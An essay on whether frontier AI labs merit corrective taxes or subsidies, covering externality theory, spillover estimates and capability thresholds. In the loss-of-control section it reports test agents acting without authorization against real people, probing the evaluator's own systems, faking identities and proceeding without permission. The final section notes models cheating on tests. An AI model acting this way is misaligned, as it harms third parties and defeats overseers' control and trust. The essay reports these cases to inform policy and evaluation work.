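# Governing Frontier AI When Its External Effects Turn from Beneficial to Catastrophic

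## External effects, corrective taxes and frontier AI labs

An external effect, or externality, is a gain or loss that an activity causes for others and that its price does not reflect. Examples include the loss when factory smoke dirties a neighbor's washing and the gain when firms learn from another firm's research without paying for it. The usual remedy for a harm is a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which charges whoever causes the harm an amount equal to it. If the effect is a benefit, the state pays a subsidy instead. This remedy is hard to apply to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them). Their progress helps other firms, which use their models, copy their methods and build on both, but at some higher level of capability the same progress may expose everyone to catastrophe.

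Corrective taxes are also called Pigouvian taxes, after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou collected cases where an investment's return to the investor differed from its return to society. A lighthouse helps ships that pay no toll. Research and invention, which Pigou ranked as the most important case, often bring the inventor little because the reward soon passes to the public as lower prices. Other investments do harm, as when a landowner's game preserve overruns the neighbors with rabbits or the drinks trade makes extra policemen and prisons necessary. Pigou thought the obvious remedies were "bounties and taxes". Medema (2020), in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, found that economists almost entirely ignored such effects for more than three decades afterward, and in the 1950s treated them mainly as an obstacle to proving that competitive markets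 are efficient.

The textbook chapter *Externalities* limits the term to direct effects and excludes those that reach people only through prices, because a buyer gains what a seller loses when a price falls. By this definition, a software company that loses customers to a lab's cheaper product suffers no external effect. A hospital does if attackers use the lab's model to break into its records, and a start-up benefits from one if its engineers learn a training method from the lab's published work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts higher electricity bills near data centers among AI's external effects. The part of the increase that comes only from greater demand looks like an ordinary price effect, but the part that comes from utilities spreading the cost of unused capacity over other customers is more plausibly external.

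### A pollution case in which the tax works

Economists set the tax by the marginal external effect, which is the external effect of one more unit of the activity, at its current level. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, part of an online economics textbook, works through an invented case. Plantations grow bananas with a pesticide that pollutes the water on which local fishermen depend. Bananas sell for $400 a ton, and the costs of one more ton rise with output:

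| Output (tons a year) | Cost to the plantations of one more ton | Harm to the fishermen from one more ton | Full cost of one more ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 38,000 | $295 | $105 | $400 |
| 80,000 | $400 | $275 | $675 |

Left alone, the plantations expand until one more ton costs them as much as it sells for, which happens at 80,000 tons. That last ton earns them no profit and costs the fishermen $275. The best output for everyone together is 38,000 tons, where the full cost of one more ton, including the cost to the fishermen, equals the price. A tax of $105 a ton leaves the plantations with $295 a ton, so they stop at 38,000 tons.

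The plantations lose an average profit of $52.50 on each of the 42,000 tons they no longer grow, or about $2.2 million in total. The fishermen avoid at least $105 of harm per ton, or more than $4.4 million. Society therefore gains overall, but the plantations also pay almost $4 million in tax, which leaves them much worse off.

The right tax is $105 a ton, the marginal harm at the output the plantations should end up producing. An inspector measuring the marginal harm on the day the tax comes in would find $275. A tax that high would leave the plantations with $125 a ton, less than even their first ton costs to grow, and they would shut down. So the regulator has to know how the harm varies with output, and an accurate measurement at today's output is not enough. CORE Econ acknowledges that such costs are hard to measure.

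Some harm also remains after the tax takes effect, since the last ton still costs the fishermen $105. The economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine made the general point in a 1962 paper, which the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem quotes at length. External effects can persist at the best attainable outcome, so their existence alone doesn't justify intervening. The case for intervening depends on whether changing the activity would produce more gain than loss.

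The banana example is based on a real case, in which growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used the pesticide chlordecone even though alternatives existed. A tax on bananas would have been misdirected, because the pesticide caused the harm. CORE Econ adds that the harm was so large that charging growers for all of it would have ended the pesticide's use. The government banned chlordecone in 1993, fourteen years after it was first listed as a carcinogen. Anyone who proposes to tax "AI" also has to decide whether to tax the product as a whole or the specific source of harm.

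### One hill or several

The banana tax works so well because the net gain to everybody, plantations included, rises with output to a single peak at 38,000 tons and then falls. The tax makes the plantations' own profit peak at the same output, which they can find by small steps, growing a little more whenever that pays.

Net benefit has a single peak because the cost curve is convex, meaning that each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. With a fixed price, once one more unit costs more than it is worth, so does every later unit, and producing more cannot raise net benefit. If the curve is nonconvex, the cost of a further unit falls at some point, so net benefit may dip and then rise to a second peak. Each peak is then a local optimum, an outcome that no small change improves, though a large change might.

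Pigou saw this difficulty and used the same picture. Where several such summits exist, Pigou wrote, "only one of them is the highest hill-top of all". There could be several because larger-scale production may allow better organization and so lower costs, or because people may acquire a lasting taste for a thing, such as music or tobacco, by consuming it. The marginal test checks whether shifting a little more effort from one use to another would raise the total. No small shift would raise it from any summit, so policymakers cannot use the test to identify the highest one. A point partway up the tallest hill may even be better than a lower summit, although a small shift from that point would still raise the total.

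For this situation Pigou proposed a temporary bounty, large enough to move an industry off its present hill and withdrawn once it had settled on the higher one. He thought this was the sound core of the argument for protecting infant industries, provided that the state picks the right industries, gives the right amount and stops at the right time. Meeting those conditions requires knowing the whole landscape, whereas setting an ordinary corrective tax requires knowing only the ground near one summit. With a dangerous technology, the state may instead need to keep an industry from leaving a good hill.

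An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. The term describes incentives, whereas "local optimum" describes how good an outcome is, so an equilibrium can be bad. The textbook chapter *Externalities* illustrates this with typists who choose between the Qwerty keyboard and a faster rival, Dvorak. Each typist does better with the layout that most others use, so everyone using Dvorak is an equilibrium, and so is everyone using Qwerty. A mixture can also be an equilibrium, but any small disturbance tips it toward one extreme. If enough typists use Qwerty at the start, the group stays with the slower keyboard because no typist gains by switching alone. AI labs that each hurry because the others do may be stuck in a similar way.

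### Bargaining, and what many victims do to it

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the parties to an external effect might settle it themselves. In the banana example, the plantations earn nothing on the 80,000th ton and the fishermen would pay up to $275 to prevent it, so both sides would gain from a deal. Further deals follow until output reaches 38,000 tons, where one more ton is worth $105 to the plantations and costs the fishermen $105. If the fishermen instead had a legal right to clean water, the plantations would buy permission to grow the same 38,000 tons. Under ideal conditions, then, legal rights affect who pays whom but not how much is produced.

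*Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund primer by Helbling, lists those strict conditions: clear property rights, low bargaining costs, no uncertainty, and no party that knows more than the other. Greenhouse gases don't meet them because no one owns the atmosphere and everyone benefits from protecting it. Each victim gains from a polluter's restraint whether or not they help pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

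An AI catastrophe would be what Baltzly (2024), in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, calls a "ubiquitous externality", one that affects every member of the community. Suppose a lab would accept $8 billion to hold back a dangerous model. That is about a dollar for each person alive, surely worth paying to avoid a catastrophe, but no individual has a reason to contribute. People not yet born cannot contribute at all. It is also unsettled whether the public should pay, since paying presumes that the lab has a right to build the model. A lab that took the money would also have trouble proving that it had kept its promise, an obstacle that Helbling notes for polluters too.

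Bargaining works better for a lab's beneficial effects. Firms that use a lab's models already pay for access, and patents and licenses let the lab collect on some of its inventions. The lab isn't paid for spillovers, the benefits that other firms get from its progress for free. Private contracts can therefore capture part of the good that a lab does for others, but hardly any of the catastrophic risk. If contracts are the only remedy, the lab's incentives favor more capability even when the benefits and risks to others are equally large.

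### One activity with two opposite effects

Pigou listed research among the activities that deserve a subsidy. That still seems right for most research, including much of what frontier labs do. But the activity at issue here is raising model capability, and the skills that make a model useful to a software firm also make it useful to someone attacking that firm. Faivre and Cen include both cyberattacks and catastrophic risk (loss of control over AI systems, or their use to make bioweapons) among the costs that labs impose on others and do not account for when deciding what to release and how much to scale.

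Faivre and Cen's treatment of the corrective tax shows that the standard tool is far from ready for this case. The rate should approximate the marginal external cost, yet for catastrophic risk they describe capability, probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative". They also reserve the word "externality" for harms, while acknowledging that benefits can be external too. That is reasonable in a survey of damage but a serious omission when setting a rate, because the correct charge on a step in capability is the harm minus the external benefit. At low levels of capability, the result may well be negative, which would justify a subsidy.

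A tax or subsidy based only on marginal effects can still work when an external effect changes from benefit to harm. If the benefit of each further step shrinks smoothly to zero and then becomes a growing harm, social welfare can still have a single peak, and a schedule that moves from subsidy to tax could lead a lab to it. But the harm may instead jump at a threshold. The marginal effect just below that threshold is still a benefit, so a subsidy matched to it speeds the lab toward the danger. Harm can also stop growing. Another barrel of waste does nothing to a lake that is already dead, so a tax equal to the marginal harm falls to zero where the damage is worst. Patterns like these can create a second peak in social welfare, which makes the ordinary tax fail.

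### Three things that can change sign

People who say that AI's external effect "turns negative" may have any of three claims in mind: that the total effect has changed sign, that the marginal effect has, or that the effect of slowing down has. The first two are easiest to separate with figures. These are invented, in billions of dollars a year, and leave out the lab's own profit:

| Capability level | Effect of this step on others (marginal) | Effect on others of all steps so far (total) |
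|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +40 |
| 2 | +25 | +65 |
| 3 | +5 | +70 |
| 4 | −30 | +40 |
| 5 | −90 | −50 |
| 6 | +20 | −30 |

At level 4, the marginal effect turns negative while the total is still well above zero. A lab at this level can truthfully say that the world has gained from its work, but that does not justify the last step. Society lost from that step if the lab's own gain from it was less than $30 billion. At level 6, the marginal effect is positive and the total is negative, perhaps because the new model is mainly good for defending against the previous one. The step deserves support, even though others would have been better off had the lab never begun. The total matters for deciding whether to permit the whole line of work, and the marginal effect matters for setting the rate of a tax or subsidy on the next step.

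Slowing down needs separate analysis because it affects when and how carefully labs develop AI, as well as how far they go. At a harmless level of capability, delay only postpones the spillovers that benefit other firms. At a dangerous level, the effect of delay depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe strikes per unit of time, given that it has not struck yet. Suppose a lab at full speed needs two years to get through a dangerous stage to a safer one, with a hazard of 1 percent a year. Its total risk is about 2 percent. If it takes five years and the hazard stays the same, the risk rises to nearly 5 percent. If the extra time goes into testing and security that cut the hazard to 0.2 percent a year, the risk over five years is only about 1 percent. Taking five years instead of two lowers the total risk only if the hazard falls below roughly 0.4 percent a year.

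So whether slowing down helps or harms depends on what the lab does with the time, whether a safer stage lies ahead, and whether a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime. The marginal column includes none of these factors. A tax on each step up in capability could have the correct sign at level 4 and still raise the risk, if the lab responds by delaying the next step and staying longer at a dangerous level without making it any safer.

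## Measuring what one lab's progress does for other firms

If the right charge on a step in capability is the harm to others minus the benefit to others, a regulator must estimate the benefit. The estimate should include only gains that earn the lab nothing. The total amount that AI customers gain is far too large, because customers pay for much of what they gain, and the lab already counts that money when it decides whether to build a better model.

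### Paid and unpaid gains

A lab's progress reaches other firms through five main channels, most of which mix paid and unpaid gains:

| Channel | What the lab earns | What others get free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and better services | Subscriptions and usage fees | Any value to customers above the price |
| Published methods | Usually nothing | Research that other developers need not repeat |
| Open-weight models | Fees for hosting or support, if the lab sells them | A model that anyone can download, run and modify |
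| Distillation | The ordinary fee for each answer | Skills that another developer's model acquires from the answers |
| Defensive uses | Fees from whoever searches for flaws | Safer software for everyone else who runs it |

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, pays the usual fee, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The fee covers the answers but not the skills the weaker model learns from them.

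A company that would have paid $100 for a service priced at $60 gains $40. That gain is not strictly an external effect, because the company gets it through a trade at an agreed price. It still belongs in the calculation, because a lab that looks only at its revenue will undervalue improvements that mostly benefit its customers.

Rival labs' losses reduce the total. When customers switch to a better model, the profit their old supplier loses becomes part of the winner's reward but adds nothing to the total benefit to society. This loss also comes through the market, so it falls outside the textbook definition of an externality. But an estimate that omits it overstates how underpaid the lab's work is.

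### How little innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have captured about 2.2 percent of the benefit from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They captured about 7 percent in the first year, and their extra profit then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired, competitors imitated them and better products appeared. On an innovation worth $100 million a year to society, the innovator would keep $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the tenth.

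Nordhaus used the estimate to question the stock prices of the late 1990s. The value of computer, software and telecommunications firms had risen by about $6 trillion, which might have made sense if the firms could keep 90 percent of the gains from their innovations. His figures supported a rise of only $400 billion. A lab's stock market value is also a poor guide to its social value, because it reflects the gains investors expect the lab to keep.

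The other 98 percent should not be used to set the size of a subsidy, because the estimate is an average over industries as different as drugs and weather forecasting, and much of the benefit reached customers as lower prices. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between what firms learned from an innovator and what they lost to it.

### Telling shared knowledge from lost sales

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated technology spillovers from lost sales by measuring how close American firms were in technology and, independently, how close they were in their markets. Suppose firm A spends more on research. If firm B works on similar technology but sells to different customers, it can learn from A and has no sales to lose to it. If B sells similar products based on different technology, it can lose sales to A and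 has little to learn from it. Most pairs of firms fall between these cases, so the method needs many pairs.

Closeness in technology comes from patents. For each firm, the economists list the share of its patents in each of more than 400 technology classes. If *T* is that list, the closeness of firms *i* and *j* is

(*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| × |*T*ⱼ|)

which equals 1 when the two firms patent in the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. A firm that splits its patents evenly between chips and batteries has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm that patents only chips. If the chip firm has built up $100 million of research, it adds $71 million to the pool of knowledge from which the first firm might learn. Adding up all other firms in this way gives the size of the knowledge pool. The same formula, applied to each firm's sales by industry, gives a second pool that measures exposure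 to rivals' research. The economists then estimate how a firm's market value, patents, productivity and research spending vary with each pool.

Firms may also raise their research together because a field has become promising, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax credits, which alter the cost of research for reasons largely unrelated to its promise. They found that knowledge spillovers outweighed lost sales, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). In what they call a rough calculation, they put the return on additional research at 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm.

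The four-to-one ratio supports subsidies for research in general, but it is a poor guide to frontier labs. These labs work on much the same technology and sell to much the same customers, so comparing them does little to separate what a firm gains from a rival's knowledge from what it loses in sales to that rival. Patent counts also miss much of the labs' know-how, which spreads through papers, departing staff and model outputs.

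*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) offers more direct evidence on lost sales. It uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. In its main calculation, the profit that a better model takes from rivals equals 74 percent of the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. The paper's figures imply that if a small improvement is worth $100 to the lab, about $50 of that comes out of rivals' profits, while buyers gain about $67 beyond what they pay. The improvement is therefore worth about $117 to society ($100 − $50 + $67), 17 percent more than to the lab.

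The ratio of 0.74 depends on assumptions about profit margins and buyers' sensitivity to price. Under other assumptions it ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, so buyers' unpaid gain stays the larger of the two. The data omit large negotiated contracts and the labs' own consumer apps. More importantly for a subsidy, the 17 percent covers only customers and lost sales, and anything labs learn from one another would add to it.

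### Copying and the open-weight lag

How quickly other developers catch up gives some idea of those knowledge spillovers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. It found that the open-weight models trailed by four months on average from January to May 2026. Its list *Open-weight models* records a gap of about three months in October 2025 and an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

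The gap is somewhat longer for hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the gap in everyday work may be wider than in these test results.

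A short lag does not prove a large spillover, because developers of open-weight models do their own research and some would have reached the same capability without help. Suppose a lab's new capability brings other firms $1 billion a month in free gains, and another lab would have developed it independently four months later. The first lab then contributed $4 billion, however long the capability remains useful. The head start may be much shorter. Zhang and colleagues found that each of four leading models faced a comparable release from a rival more than once every two weeks. But if those rivals caught up by copying, the first lab also deserves credit for part of their progress.

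The dispute over Chinese developers centers on how much they copy. In September 2026 several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) gives some support to the point about American companies. It describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, though those models were released for that purpose.

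Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and described increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. This practice, known as distillation, is well documented, but its contribution to Chinese developers' progress is not. The size of the spillover depends on how far their own research would have taken them without American models' answers. An American regulator might count the spillover as a loss, since Reuters reported that distillation could weaken US limits on chip sales to China.

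### Falling prices and adopting firms

Price data show how much of the benefit reaches customers, but estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six tests and found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared list prices across the market after adjusting for capability. The price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent, but it did not fall over the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's data also do not establish that the price of a completed task fell, since that depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each.

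Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score, whereas Zhu estimated prices across models of all abilities. Zhu's figure is closer to what a typical customer experiences, although it leaves out discounts. Neither figure measures benefit, because a steep fall in price brings little benefit when few people still want the product.

One lab is also not responsible for the whole decline in prices. Zhu found that prices fell almost entirely because new models arrived, often from competitors, while existing models' prices barely changed. Better chips also lower costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of better methods by tracking open-weight models, whose prices are less likely to reflect changes in profit margins, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

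An adopting firm's gain is the extra value of its output minus what it pays for AI. That payment can be substantial. IMD, a business school, reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool costing $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. If the engineers' extra work were worth $15 million a month and the bill were $10 million, Uber's gain would be $5 million a month. Measuring only the rise in output would overstate that gain threefold.

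### Finding and fixing software flaws

Defensive uses probably come closest to a pure spillover. A company that pays to find and fix a flaw in widely used software also protects every other user. Open-weight models let others do such work without a lab's permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. It also reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article calls this overstated, arguing that attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals.

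Evidence from October 2026 supports the critic on speed. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, and the benefit of finding flaws depends on how quickly that happens. A lag of several months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare, especially if labs let them use new models first.

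### Where estimates go wrong

A hypothetical example shows how much a careless estimate can differ from a careful one. A new model lets customers produce $12 billion more a year than they did with their old tools, and they pay $8 billion more for AI. Other firms gain $4 billion from published methods, copied skills and safer software, while rival labs lose $3 billion in profit.

The customers' $12 billion gain is before their $8 billion in extra payments, so their net gain is $4 billion. The $4 billion in spillovers brings the benefit to $8 billion, and subtracting the rivals' $3 billion in losses leaves $5 billion. Adding the customers' $12 billion, the payments and the spillovers would give $24 billion, almost five times as much, because it counts the payments twice and leaves out the rivals' losses.

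Even a correct figure for past models can mislead about the next one. In the earlier table of capability levels, the first three steps bring others an average of $23 billion each, but the fourth costs them $30 billion. A regulator could not foresee that loss from data on the first three steps. Estimates drawn from decades of ordinary corporate research have the same limitation, because that research posed no comparable danger.

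Falling prices can mislead in the same way, because they help attackers as well as customers. On tasks that both models solved reliably in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A price index counts the lower price as progress even if the task is breaking into a network.

### What a subsidy would have to cover

A subsidy for a lab's next step should cover the unpaid gains to customers and other firms from that step, minus rivals' lost profits and any harm. It should count only benefits that would not have arrived anyway or, if the lab merely brings them forward, the value of having them sooner. Paying for a model that the lab would have built without help gives money to its shareholders without adding any benefit for others. A national government also has to decide whether to pay for gains that go to foreign firms. This matters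 a great deal for open-weight models when they can cross borders freely.

Knowledge spillovers are the largest gap in the evidence, so any rate for capability as a whole would be little better than a guess. Paying for particular sources of benefit may be more practical, just as taxing the pesticide made more sense than taxing the bananas. A government could reward labs for fixing flaws in shared software or for publishing methods that are safe to share, though full publication may also affect how hard rivals race. These payments would not require putting a value on capability itself, and they would not automatically grow as models became more dangerous.

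## Finding where the benefit turns into danger

A regulator who wants to support a lab's safe steps and stop its dangerous ones has to find the step at which the effect on others turns from beneficial to harmful. Nobody can measure danger directly, so the regulator must also choose something measurable to trigger the rule.

### Capability, spread and the lead over defenses

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capabilities as the source of danger, because the same biological skill can serve medical research or a weapon. On this view, the danger begins once the model exists, whether or not the lab releases it. This fits a model that might escape its developer's control or one that speeds up research on its successors, since both can happen inside the lab.

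For weapons and cyberattacks, the danger also depends on how many people can use the model without safeguards. A model that can break into networks does little harm while fifty vetted engineers use it, and far more once anyone can download it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open-weight models because no one controls access. If the danger depends mainly on how widely a capability is available, its effects may turn from beneficial to harmful only when open-weight developers catch up. Their lag of four to seven months in hacking skill gives a rough estimate of when that would happen, although AISI warns that the lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

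Danger may also depend on how far models are ahead of defenses and safety knowledge. Suppose defenders start 8 points ahead of attackers on some scale, attackers gain 10 points a year from better models, and defenders gain 6. Attackers catch up after two years. If defenders also gained 10 points a year, attackers would never catch up, however capable the models became. A limit fixed in advance at the capability models reach after two years would then block models that do no net harm.

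When a rule should take effect depends on the source of the danger. If capability alone is dangerous, the rule has to apply before training or internal use. If the danger comes from spread, the rule can wait until the weights are about to become public. If it depends on how far capabilities are ahead of defenses, someone has to keep revising the capability level that triggers the rule.

### Cyberattacks

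Evaluators know most about hacking, because they can build a mock network and let a model attack it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

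AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical run by the better model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the test to go unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

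That answers only part of the question left open in April. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI responders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services sooner than intended. Zorz also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might do better than a model working alone.

Tests on real software support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" tier. A model can reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule that level out. Acting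 when danger cannot be ruled out is a much stricter rule than acting once danger is proven, and a regulator has to say which one applies.

### Biological weapons

AISI can let a model take over a mock company, but nobody can release a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions for a biological weapon work. Evaluators have to test parts of the task, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and then judge whether success on those parts would be enough to produce a weapon. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, practical skill and time.

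Judgments about biology are therefore more tentative. In September 2025 Chin found no credible claims that models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a bioweapon. That finding doesn't show how much models help people follow known routes, which could be dangerous enough if many more people could do it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats the cyber danger as already present but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow". He runs Anthropic, which would have to comply with the testing rules the essay proposes.

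### Loss of control

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine hacking test. Some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In another case, where a configuration error had made a test impossible to solve, AISI found that the model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent evaluators saw the model attempt simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software and create fake identities. GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

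These cases show that agents sometimes go beyond their task when testers ask them to hack, give them internet access and switch off some safeguards. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. To estimate those, an evaluator needs to know the number of opportunities as well as incidents, because three incidents in a hundred runs would justify a very different rule from three in a million.

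### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research makes the other dangers worse by leaving defenders and safety researchers less time to respond, though it may never hurt anyone directly. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

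Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim with less certainty. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. If a legal trigger had been set at 2, that difference of 0.03 would have decided whether it applied, even though METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3.

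METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

Experiments have not settled the size of the effect either. METR (2026) found that AI made software developers' tasks take 19 percent longer in early 2025. A later METR study cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

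### Whether there is a threshold to find

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI becomes dangerous at some particular level of capability. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and institutions adapt, which would leave time to correct problems. They also argue that developers cannot make a model safe in isolation, since the same request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster. They mainly favor resilience, such as stronger defenses, and are skeptical of restricting who can have the technology.

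AISI's results give some support to the view that small gains at each step of an attack can produce a sudden, threshold-like jump in complete attacks. When Mythos Preview arrived, full completions of The Last Ones went from none to three in ten, while the average number of steps completed rose only from 16, by the next-best model, to 22 out of 32. A model with a 90 percent chance of getting through each of 32 steps finishes about 3 percent of the time, and raising that chance to 97 percent lets it finish 38 percent of the time. A regulator who tracked the steps would have seen the jump coming, but it still matters because the worst harm comes from complete attacks.

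Some catastrophic dangers may have no jump. Chin lists gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss. If people hand over decisions to AI systems little by little, there may be no single step to forbid.

The argument that AI spreads slowly applies better to its benefits than to its misuse. A bank may need years to rebuild its procedures around a new model, while a criminal needs only the model and a target. Copying takes months, and research inside a lab does not depend on adoption in the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that attackers face obstacles too, and Zero Energy left out a defender who responds to alarms, which is an important obstacle.

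A rule can set a threshold even when the danger rises smoothly, as speed limits do for the risk of a crash. If the danger from AI also rises smoothly, setting the limit slightly too high does slightly more harm, but if the danger jumps at some point, the same mistake could be disastrous. A regulator who can't tell which is true has reason to set the limit well below the suspected jump and to fund defenses that may raise the point at which it occurs.

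### Choosing what triggers a rule

The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model (training compute), its results on capability tests, and an outside assessor's estimate of the risk:

| Trigger | Cost | Delay | Ease of gaming | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | None, since the lab plans it before training | Fairly easy, through distillation or more computation after training | Flags large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones |
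| Capability tests | Low per run, high to build and update | Weeks or months | Possible for both labs and models | Miss skills nobody tested and flag skills that defenses would stop |
| Assessors' estimates | High | Months | Possible, since the lab controls much of the evidence | Vary with the assessor's judgment and access |

Training compute is the only one of these measures available before the model exists, which matters most if the danger begins inside the lab. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Distillation transfers skills for much less computation. A limit on training compute also misses gains from computation used when the model runs. AISI found that Mythos Preview's attacks kept improving as it used more computation during the test, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

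Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but they go out of date. AISI built its Zero Energy test with a security company, and government specialists helped review it, but models solved it sooner than expected. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin said evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking capability was doubling every eight months, then cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

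Testing can also stop. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the July incident and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that required those tests before release would have forced labs to wait or the regulator to waive the tests. Test results can also mislead in both directions. A model that cheats looks more capable than it is, and AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a lower bound. A model looks less capable than it is when the lab makes little effort to bring out its skills.

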